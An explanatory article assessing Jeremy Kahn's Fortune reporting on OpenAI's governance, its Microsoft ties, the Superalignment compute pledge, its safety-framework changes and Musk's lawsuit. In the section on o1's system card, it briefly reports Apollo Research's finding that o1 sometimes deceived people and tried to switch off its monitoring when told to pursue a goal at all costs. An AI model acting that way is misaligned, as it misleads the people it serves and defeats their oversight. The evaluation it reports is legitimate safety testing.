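# Jeremy Kahn's reporting on OpenAI's shift toward a for-profit structure

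## How was OpenAI structured, and what flaw did Kahn see in it?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and became much more like an ordinary business over the next decade. Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of the American business magazine Fortune, covered much of that change. He first worked at Fortune from 1997 to 2004, later spent eight years at Bloomberg, and returned in 2019, according to his Fortune author page, *Jeremy Kahn*. His book *Mastering AI* appeared in July 2024. His reported articles are based on documents and interviews, though he often adds his own judgment. In Eye on AI, the Fortune newsletter of which he is lead author, he mostly gives opinions on the news.

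### From nonprofit to capped profit

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, feared that Google would own the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and they thought DeepMind might build AGI first. They set up OpenAI as a rival nonprofit, and donors pledged $1 billion. By its own count, OpenAI received only $130.5 million in donations in its nonprofit years, as Kahn noted in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (2023), the article that contains his main criticism of the structure.

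Musk's departure made the shortage worse. The founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm, and Musk, who had given $38 million, wanted control of it. The others refused, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), and Musk left the board in February 2018. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019), Kahn repeated OpenAI's explanation that Musk left because of a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. By November 2023 Kahn was describing a quarrel over control, as Altman did when he testified in 2026.

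In March 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and any return beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for the first round (OpenAI, 2019). In TechCrunch's example, if a $10 million investment generated $1.5 billion, the investor would receive at most $1 billion and the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor, and by 2021 Altman said it was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

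Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Kahn reported the terms from documents in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023). Once the first investors had their capital back, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered $13 billion. Its share would then fall to 49% until it had earned a profit of $92 billion, about seven times its investment. Other investors and employees would also take 49%, until they had earned some $150 billion. After that, the shares would revert to the nonprofit. Kahn wrote that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft".

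That reporting has held up well. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, Musk's lawyer questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that contained the same $92 billion figure. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, reported that a footnote increased the figure by 20% a year from 2025, which could roughly double it within four years. A cap that high seems unlikely to restrain anyone. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, made the same point in a July 2019 email, one of more than 200 court documents GeekWire reviewed. She wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and therefore not "terribly constraining".

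The cap determined who got the money, but the nonprofit's board had ultimate control. The nonprofit owned a small management company, which controlled a holding company owned by the nonprofit, employees and venture investors. The holding company owned most of the operating business, in which Microsoft was a minority investor. Nonprofit control, which is central to the rest of the story, meant that the nonprofit could appoint and remove the people who ran the business, while investors could not.

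Kahn wrote that all six seats on the nonprofit's board had to go to people with no financial interest in the companies under it. His colleague Jessica Mathews (2023) described the same rule in *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*. OpenAI's 2019 announcement, however, allowed a minority of directors to hold stakes but barred them from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI may have tightened the rule after 2019, or Fortune may have overstated it. Either way, half of the six directors in November 2023 (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) were senior employees of the business they oversaw.

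### The "time bomb"

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as a director, and Brockman resigned from the company within hours. Kahn's article came out that Sunday morning, while Altman was reportedly negotiating to return.

In Kahn's view, Altman had designed the structure both to raise the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars that AGI might cost and to keep any single technology company from controlling the result. But Altman then relied on one such company, Microsoft, for most of the money and for the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. "From that moment on, the structure was basically a time bomb," Kahn wrote. He argued that OpenAI had in effect handed Microsoft control, "even if that control wasn't codified in any formal governance mechanism".

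He backed this with figures. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion since 2019 but, according to a Semafor report he cited, had delivered only a fraction of it. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. Revenue had since jumped to about $80 million a month, but costs had probably jumped too. Training GPT-4 alone had cost more than $100 million, and one rough estimate put the cost of running ChatGPT at $700,000 a day. OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres, and could not easily move them because chips were scarce worldwide. Nadella could therefore threaten to cut off OpenAI's compute and withhold the next instalment of cash, and could do serious damage before its lawyers got to court.

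Some of this account is better supported than the rest. The 2022 loss figure came from documents Fortune had seen, though Kahn's January story had given it as a projection. He said nobody outside OpenAI knew how fast it was spending in 2023, the year that mattered. He also inferred that Nadella could threaten to cut off compute, but did not report that Nadella had done so.

Kahn had raised this worry four years earlier, in a 2019 article that contrasted the Microsoft deal with OpenAI's founding promise to stay clear of corporate interests. Brockman replied at the time that the two did not conflict, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology and would refuse any licence that hurt the mission. His answer explained OpenAI's freedom under the contract, but not whether OpenAI could still use that freedom once it had no other supplier.

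Kahn concluded that if the board asked Altman back and resigned, "it will prove that Altman's structure failed". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No one person should be trusted here*, called this a "brilliant analysis" and quoted it at length. Marcus offered no separate evidence, but unlike Kahn, he blamed employees as well as investors for overriding the board.

### Who brought Altman back?

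Most of the decisive events came after Kahn had published, and they more or less fulfilled his condition. On Sunday evening Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. On Monday OpenAI's staff sent the board a petition threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees joined the threat, according to another Fortune journalist, Paige Hagy (2023). On Tuesday Microsoft confirmed that it would hire anyone who came, and that night OpenAI announced Altman's return. Of the four directors who had fired him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

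Kahn's prediction may not have come true for the reason he gave. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry that December because it suspected, much as Kahn did, that the crisis had revealed or increased Microsoft's control. After reading internal documents from both companies, it concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". It found that the board had fired Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft and had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the directors, and OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition. But the CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

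Nadella's testimony in 2026 is consistent with that account, though he had reason to play down his part. He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman and acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, as Dorothy Atkins (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*. He had feared that employees would leave in large numbers, perhaps for Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

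Microsoft's influence is difficult to separate from the staff's. The threat by several hundred employees to resign was much more credible because Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, had promised them all jobs. But Microsoft's offer mattered little unless the staff wanted to follow Altman. Employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy their profit shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Kahn had pointed out on the Sunday that the prospect of losing the sale might push staff to threaten to leave. The revolt was also not entirely spontaneous. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra.

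Kahn's article included most of these points, but it gave Microsoft the headline and the employees only a paragraph. Later evidence suggests the employees deserved at least as much attention. Kahn also wrote that Microsoft could cut off cash and compute, but the leverage it visibly used was offering people jobs.

### Leverage and control

Merger law has terms for what Kahn was trying to describe. The CMA distinguishes "material influence", where an investor can sway a company's policy, from "de facto control", where it can determine that policy. Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA found that Microsoft had a "high level" of material influence but not de facto control.

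The firing is the best evidence that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. If it had, it would have heard about the chief executive's dismissal before the final hour and would presumably have stopped it. Paolo Confino (2023), writing in Fortune the day after Kahn, concluded from the firing that Microsoft, despite its billions, still could not tell OpenAI what to do. Earlier the same day as Confino, Mathews had sided more with Kahn and quoted him, attributing Microsoft's influence to its operating relationship with OpenAI rather than to any right it held as an investor.

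Two facts count against this. The CMA was judging the partnership as it stood in March 2025, after OpenAI had found new investors and won the right to buy some compute elsewhere, and it said these changes affected its decision. In November 2023, Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier. OpenAI also changed its account during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft did not have even material influence over it. By September 2024, when it had a restructuring to negotiate with Microsoft, it was giving the CMA examples of how Microsoft used its influence.

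On the last day of the crisis, Altman also texted Nadella and his colleagues the names of possible new directors, and Nadella answered "No" to one of them. GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto". Nadella testified that OpenAI's people had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. One exchange supports him. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to the economist Larry Summers, but Summers got the seat anyway. Still, OpenAI's founders had set out to keep AGI away from big technology companies, and they probably did not expect one of those companies to screen directors.

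Some of Microsoft's power was formal, contrary to Kahn's account, and this strengthens his case. The agreements of 2019 and 2021 entitled Microsoft to a seat on the nonprofit's board, a right Kahn had reported in 2019. Microsoft never used it, and the 2023 agreement dropped it. More important, an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 gave investors approval over "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure. Votes were weighted by the size of each investment, and Microsoft had put in 85% of the total. It could therefore block a reorganisation, although it could not choose OpenAI's chief executive.

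"Control" was too strong a word, but a narrower version of Kahn's claim holds. The board had the legal power to fire Altman but could not enforce that decision against the people who supplied the money, the computers and the work. Altman's return shows that the structure failed in this respect, though not that Microsoft alone caused the failure.

### Dependence in both directions

Kahn's 2023 article says less about how a fight would have hurt Microsoft. Microsoft had built its Copilot products on OpenAI's models, so cutting OpenAI off would have damaged its own business too. Nadella testified that the investment had meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

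In his newsletter of 21 May 2024, *Microsoft must again contend with OpenAI drama*, Kahn asked how long Nadella's patience with OpenAI would last after a dispute over a chatbot voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's and a public break with a senior safety researcher. Nadella had told him that Microsoft depended on public trust for its "license to operate", and Kahn thought OpenAI's conduct could erode that trust. He saw Microsoft's other AI deals, including $1.5 billion for the Abu Dhabi company G42 and a small stake in France's Mistral, partly as a hedge against that risk. If the drama continued, he wrote, Nadella "may decide a decoupling is in order". This was speculation, and Kahn noted that the executives he had interviewed, all before the latest trouble, said they were happy with the partnership. He expected any break to come from Microsoft's unease, but when the ties loosened in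 January 2025, the CMA linked the change to OpenAI's demand for computing power.

In his 2023 article, Kahn also presented Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, as an alternative. He wrote that its structure was "much more straight forward" because it was a "B Corporation". That label is wrong, because B Corp is a certification that a private organisation, B Lab, awards to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a legal form of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Kahn described those duties correctly, so his comparison stands. He also described a second safeguard, a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic and which would gain the right to choose a majority of its directors.

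OpenAI adopted the same legal form in what later sections call the restructuring. It announced a plan in December 2024 to turn the capped-profit company into a PBC, revised the plan in May 2025 and completed it on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, ordinary shares replaced capped returns, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new company, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% and the right to appoint and replace the company's directors.

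## What did Kahn report about OpenAI's safety staff and safety promises?

Most of Kahn's reporting on safety at OpenAI came before the restructuring, while a nonprofit whose mission was safe AGI still controlled the business. Between May 2024 and April 2025, he and his colleagues described how safety staff fared under that arrangement. Their first big story concerned a promise about computing power.

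### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment, would lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company warned that such AI could lead to human extinction. It promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on the problem, spread over four years.

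The team lasted ten months. Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, Leike followed within days, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. On 21 May, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the promised compute. He relied on half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work.

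Kahn's sources said OpenAI gave each team a compute budget and reviewed it every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could request "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. The sources said leadership routinely refused Superalignment's flex requests, although the team's total never came close to the promised 20%. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was involved in the decisions. The team did publish some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

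Nobody in the story disputed that the team was short of chips. Five sources said the shortages grew worse after the 2023 board crisis, in which Sutskever had voted to fire Altman. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of chips from the start.

### What did 20% mean?

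Fortune's headline said that OpenAI "never delivered". That is harder to establish than the refusals, because nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source gave Kahn three possible readings. To compare them, let 100 units stand for a full year's use of all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023:

- At 20% each year, the team would receive 80 units over the four years.
- At 5% a year, it would receive 20 units.
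- At 1% or 2% a year for three years, with the bulk in the fourth, it would also receive 20 units, but 14 to 17 of them would arrive in the final year.

When OpenAI disbanded the team, the team was owed about 17 units on the first reading, about four on the second and one or two on the third. A team that had been getting 2% would have been badly short on the first reading and exactly on schedule on the third. All of Kahn's sources said the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 total. That shows OpenAI fell short on the first reading, but not whether it fell short on the other two. Kahn published no figure for what the team received.

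OpenAI had also pledged a fixed amount of compute, a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, and its total compute has grown enormously since.

The table illustrates a fixed pledge as a share of OpenAI's growing compute. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats these as year-end figures. Friar gave no figure for July 2023, so the table assumes 0.2 gigawatts.

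| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Share needed at 20% each year (0.04 GW) | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| Share needed at 5% a year (0.01 GW) | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Electricity is a rough measure of computation. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB200 performs about three-quarters more computation per watt than the older H100, so the pledge's share of actual computation would have shrunk faster than the table shows. However, "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had reserved but not yet received, which would make the pledged amount larger. Even on the most generous reading, the pledge probably required only a few per cent of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. OpenAI's wording made it easy to mistake the pledge for a permanent fifth of the company's computing power.

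That summer, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety policies. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, NDTV (2024) reported. Altman then wrote on X that the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company".

The 2023 announcement does not fully support either side. OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and expected "many teams to contribute", so Kahn described the promise too narrowly as a commitment to one team. But OpenAI had also said that Superalignment's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models safe. If safety work on ChatGPT now counts towards the 20%, the company has changed the promise. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still keep the original promise,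 but it made that harder by closing the team it had called its "chief basic research bet".

### Departures and exit agreements

Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported on 17 May. He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is the best corroboration of Kahn's exclusive, since Leike ran the team and had said it publicly, under his own name, four days earlier. Sutskever, by contrast, said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

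Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work". They put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to control future ones. That priority is defensible, but it differed from the one OpenAI had announced the previous July.

Other safety researchers were leaving too. The broadest estimate came from *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), an August story by Kahn's colleague Sharon Goldman. She quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, as saying that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. She named ten who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and another co-founder, John Schulman, so readers can check most of the decline. The starting figure of 30 was Kokotajlo's own and depended on whom he counted. He thought people were "individually giving up"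 as OpenAI turned towards products, but he could not speak for all of them. He also said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

The estimate later appeared without its qualifications. In October, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) wrote in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* that nearly half of "OpenAI's safety researchers" had resigned in six months. They left out that this was one former employee's estimate and that it covered only people working on the long-term risks of AGI. OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its existing models.

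Few of the people who talked to Fortune let it use their names, and Kahn explained why in May. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that let OpenAI take back their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, if they criticised it or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose the equity. After Vox exposed these terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Kwon added in his letter to the senators that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. The sources for the October investigation still asked for anonymity because they feared breaching non-disclosure clauses.

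People who risk their savings or jobs to talk to a reporter probably believe what they tell him. But readers cannot tell which sources saw the refusals themselves, or what grudges they held, as members of a disbanded team might. Since half a dozen people agree that leadership refused the team's requests, it very likely did. Their accounts are much weaker evidence of why it refused. Chips were scarce across the company, and a researcher on one team would know about its own refusals but not necessarily about other teams'. Kahn also cited no internal budget, whereas he had taken Microsoft's investment terms from documents.

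### The GPT-4o and o1 releases

The October investigation appeared a week after Murati, McGrew and another research executive, Barret Zoph, announced on the same day that they were leaving. It reported that OpenAI was releasing models faster than its safety teams could test them.

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google. One source said the safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. They begged Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches at their request, but this time she said the date could not move. The testing was not quite complete at launch, though the team's preliminary judgment was that the model was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of this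 account, and Fortune said several sources had confirmed them independently.

The more serious charge was that GPT-4o may have been too persuasive to release under OpenAI's own rules. In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating a model's dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to release it. Persuasion was one of the four dangers it tracked. A "medium" model could write about as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece, while a "high" one could match a person able to change opinion across a whole country. OpenAI promised to release only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. It rated GPT-4o "medium", but according to one source, a safety researcher found after the launch that the model might really be "high".

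OpenAI denied this. It told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determined its release dates, and that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process". It attributed the higher ratings to a flaw in the later tests. OpenAI thus confirmed that later tests had produced higher ratings but disputed whether those tests were sound, which outsiders cannot judge without seeing them. OpenAI also said that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. That is weak evidence on this risk, because people may never notice that a chatbot has talked them into something.

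The account of o1, a model OpenAI had trained to reason through problems, was new but relied largely on one source for its details. Kahn and his colleagues wrote that "many" staff thought the model was not ready for its unveiling on 12 September. The source said some employees found it too inconsistent and not safe enough. According to the source, Altman overruled objections from Murati's teams, largely because he wanted to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. The company was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. The team that refines a model's behaviour after training was still working on o1 weeks after the launch, though it would normally finish beforehand. One co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, publicly recalled "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1", but he was describing a dispute over resources and did not mention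 safety.

OpenAI supplied a statement about o1 from Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. Both sat on the board committee that oversees safety, so neither was an outside judge. They said the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered the model safely. Kahn and colleagues quoted nothing from them on whether staff had objected or why Altman was in a hurry. OpenAI disagreed with many of the article's characterisations, though it acknowledged that growing so quickly "requires growth and adaptation".

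The article also suggested that these pressures had worn Murati down. Her spokesperson denied that burnout or management problems had played any part in her leaving, and said Murati "felt it was the right time to step away". No one quoted in the article claimed to have heard otherwise from Murati, so the suggestion seems to be the reporters' inference.

### From testing to the rules themselves

Kahn gave his own opinion in Eye on AI on 17 December 2024. OpenAI had just released the full version of o1 with a "system card", a document describing a model's risks and safety test results. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found that o1 would sometimes deceive people when told to pursue a goal above all else, and in a fraction of cases tried to switch off the monitoring it had been told about. But the card did not describe the model OpenAI released because, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had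 pointed out, the company kept improving o1 during testing and did not update the results.

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that a 100-page safety report takes so long that staff have to write it while others improve the model. He added that OpenAI repeats the tests on any significantly more capable version. Kahn (2024) objected in *Top AI labs aren’t doing enough to ensure AI is safe* that outsiders had no way of checking this, and that OpenAI could test the final model if it did not believe it was in an existential race with its rivals. He compared drug companies, which need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) even to change the colour of a pill.

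The comparison is strongest on who decides, because the FDA determines which changes to a drug need its approval, whereas OpenAI determined for itself whether a new version was different enough to test again. Four months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out a rule close to roon's. Under it, a model fine-tuned from one that has stayed below the danger threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

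Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported on that revision the day after it came out. The article mainly reported that OpenAI would no longer test models for persuasion before release. It would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on watching for misuse after release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" on fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall to see an update.

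OpenAI's document supports this. OpenAI now reserved the framework for "severe harm", which it defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and stated that persuasion did not fit. It gave little argument for this, although in 2023 it had described the top level of persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which sounds severe. A safety researcher at another organisation gave Goldman and Kahn a better reason, that persuasion is hard to measure before release. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o ratings, that the tests were flawed, tends to support him. But OpenAI dropped the persuasion test at an awkward time, because recent models had already reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The old rules would have blocked them at the next level.

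Fortune made the change sound more drastic than it was on two other points. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high-risk" models with suitable precautions. But the old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, so a dangerous model could already qualify for release if its safeguards lowered the score enough. The new version also requires safeguards before release. The real loss was the score after safeguards, since OpenAI's internal safety group now judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

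They also wrote that OpenAI might release even a "critical-risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. They quoted OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which says the company "may adjust our requirements" in that case, but omitted the next sentence, which lists the conditions. OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. These limits are real, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them, and it can rewrite them. It was rewriting them again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

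### Commercial pressure or legal form?

The events Kahn covered here all took place before October 2025, so OpenAI's new legal form cannot have caused them. His sources blamed a rival's conference and a funding round, both of which OpenAI would have faced as an ordinary company. The December newsletter reported safety grades from a panel of seven experts convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI got a D+, as did Google DeepMind, which belongs to a listed company. Anthropic, a PBC, got the highest grade, a C. One panel's letter grades are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that nonprofit control was making OpenAI more careful than its competitors.

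In autumn 2024, Altman was reportedly hurrying o1 out to impress investors. He was also telling staff that the nonprofit would give up control of the business, partly to make OpenAI more attractive to those same investors. The effects of investor pressure are therefore hard to separate completely from those of the new legal structure, and a further decline in safety work after the restructuring would not by itself show that the structure was to blame.

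2024 was also not a fair test of nonprofit control at its strongest. The board could still dismiss Altman, but most of the directors who had tried to were gone. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the removal of the directors most concerned with AGI safety had "sealed the deal" for him. But if the dissenting source in Kahn's compute story is right that the shortages began in July 2023, they began under the old board, which included Sutskever, and even that board did not get his team its chips.

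## What did Kahn make of Musk's lawsuit and the former employees' objections?

On 29 February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a San Francisco court. He claimed they had broken the agreement on which he, Altman and Brockman had founded the laboratory. In his 5 March newsletter, *The legal premise of Elon Musk’s OpenAI lawsuit is weak*, Kahn thought Musk was right about how far OpenAI had strayed but doubted that he could win.

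### A fair charge and a weak case

OpenAI had promised to keep AGI out of corporate hands, and in its early years it published its research and gave its models away. By March 2024 it had a for-profit arm that investors valued at $80 billion, and it depended heavily on Microsoft. It sold access to its best models and kept important details about them secret. Kahn wrote that Musk's central charge "seems self-evident". He was describing how OpenAI had changed, which few people would dispute, and did not say it should have stayed the same.

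Kahn's first doubt was about what Musk called the "Founding Agreement", a loose set of discussions with Altman and Brockman rather than a signed contract. Many of these discussions were apparently not fully documented. Musk had to persuade a court that they were binding and overrode the OpenAI board's later decisions. Andrew Stoltmann, a securities lawyer who teaches at Northwestern University, had told Bloomberg that such discussions are known in law as "illusory promises" and are generally not enforceable. Noah Feldman, a Harvard legal scholar, had told the New York Times that the supposed contract contained "a hole you can drive a truck through". Feldman had advised Anthropic, as Kahn disclosed, so he had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI.

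Without a contract, Musk probably lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Kahn noted that even if OpenAI's board had violated its charter, in many states only the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue over it. He gave this point one sentence, but it became important a year later, when former OpenAI employees took their objections to two attorneys general.

Musk's conduct also hurt his case. He left OpenAI and withdrew his financial support after the others refused him control, which drove Altman to look for commercial backers. Most of the changes Musk complained of came after he left.

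Kahn updated the newsletter after OpenAI published a set of emails from 2015 to 2018. He wrote that the emails "seemed to indicate" that Musk had known about and approved a plan to fund the research by building commercial products. Musk also seemed to have accepted that the laboratory might have to become more secretive. Kahn was right to be cautious, because OpenAI had chosen which emails to release. But the emails made it harder for Musk to argue that his co-founders had turned to business without his knowledge.

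Kahn wrote that Musk brought such a weak case because he liked a fight, could afford one, felt betrayed by Altman and owned a competitor, xAI. Musk might also be hoping to reach discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. Embarrassing messages from Altman and Brockman would then probably become public, which Kahn wrote "may be the entire point of the lawsuit". Kahn was guessing at this motive and cited nobody close to Musk.

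Musk also claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI did not let it commercialise AGI, and the nonprofit's board had the sole right to decide when OpenAI had built it. If Musk was right, OpenAI had given Microsoft technology that Microsoft was not entitled to. Kahn did not believe that GPT-4 was AGI, but he thought the claim showed how vague the term was. He took OpenAI's charter to define AGI as software that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as people can. He asked which people that meant and how many tasks counted as "most". GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, but some people who pass it turn out to be poor lawyers.

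The charter defines AGI more strictly than Kahn's paraphrase does, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This makes Musk's claim about GPT-4 even less plausible, though Kahn's questions apply to this wording too. Kahn wrote that the lawsuit "may well have been worth it" if it did nothing but produce a better definition.

### From contract to charitable trust

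Musk dropped the state lawsuit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. That November he asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to pause OpenAI's conversion during the case. She called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch and did not stop the conversion. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing him of trying to slow it down for his own benefit. The following month the judge threw out some of his claims, including false advertising, but let others proceed. The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026.

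The case now centred on two legal ideas, charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust arises when someone gives money or property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk argued that his donations had created such a trust and that Altman and Brockman broke it when they restructured OpenAI. Unjust enrichment means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk alleged that the two men had enriched themselves as OpenAI turned from a research charity into a business. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Musk wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

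The new theory avoided part of Kahn's objection, because a trust does not require a contract between founders. But Musk still had to show that he had attached a condition to his donations. OpenAI's lawyers argued that they were unconditional, according to The Decoder (2026).

### Brockman on the stand

In his 5 May newsletter, *Musk’s court fight against OpenAI produces more heat than light*, Kahn (2026) thought Brockman's testimony the previous day had gone badly for OpenAI. Brockman admitted that he had never paid the $100,000 he once pledged to the nonprofit, yet he now held a stake in the business worth $30 billion. He had also invested in Cerebras, a chip start-up, and had not told Musk when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it. Altman was an investor too. Kahn thought this might help Musk prove unjust enrichment, although OpenAI never bought the company.

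Musk's lawyers also asked Brockman about the journal he kept in November 2017. Kahn wrote that it described Brockman as "warm to steal the nonprofit" from Musk and convert it without him. This misquotation reverses the meaning. Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The longer extracts in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026) contain the word "wrong", as does the passage from Musk's own court filing that OpenAI reproduced beside them. Kahn may have relied on a bad transcript, but he treated the line as part of the evidence that Brockman's words "may prove damning".

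Kahn quoted Brockman's other entry accurately, and it is awkward for Brockman. In it, he predicted that Musk would correctly accuse his co-founders of being dishonest about wanting a for-profit company without him. OpenAI says Musk had demanded that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit and give him two more board seats, and that they never accepted because they feared that accepting and then converting would be a lie. But this is the defendant's own reading of a private note, and the same entry contains the sentence "the true answer is that we want him out". The entry shows that Brockman wanted a for-profit company without Musk and was uneasy about how to get it.

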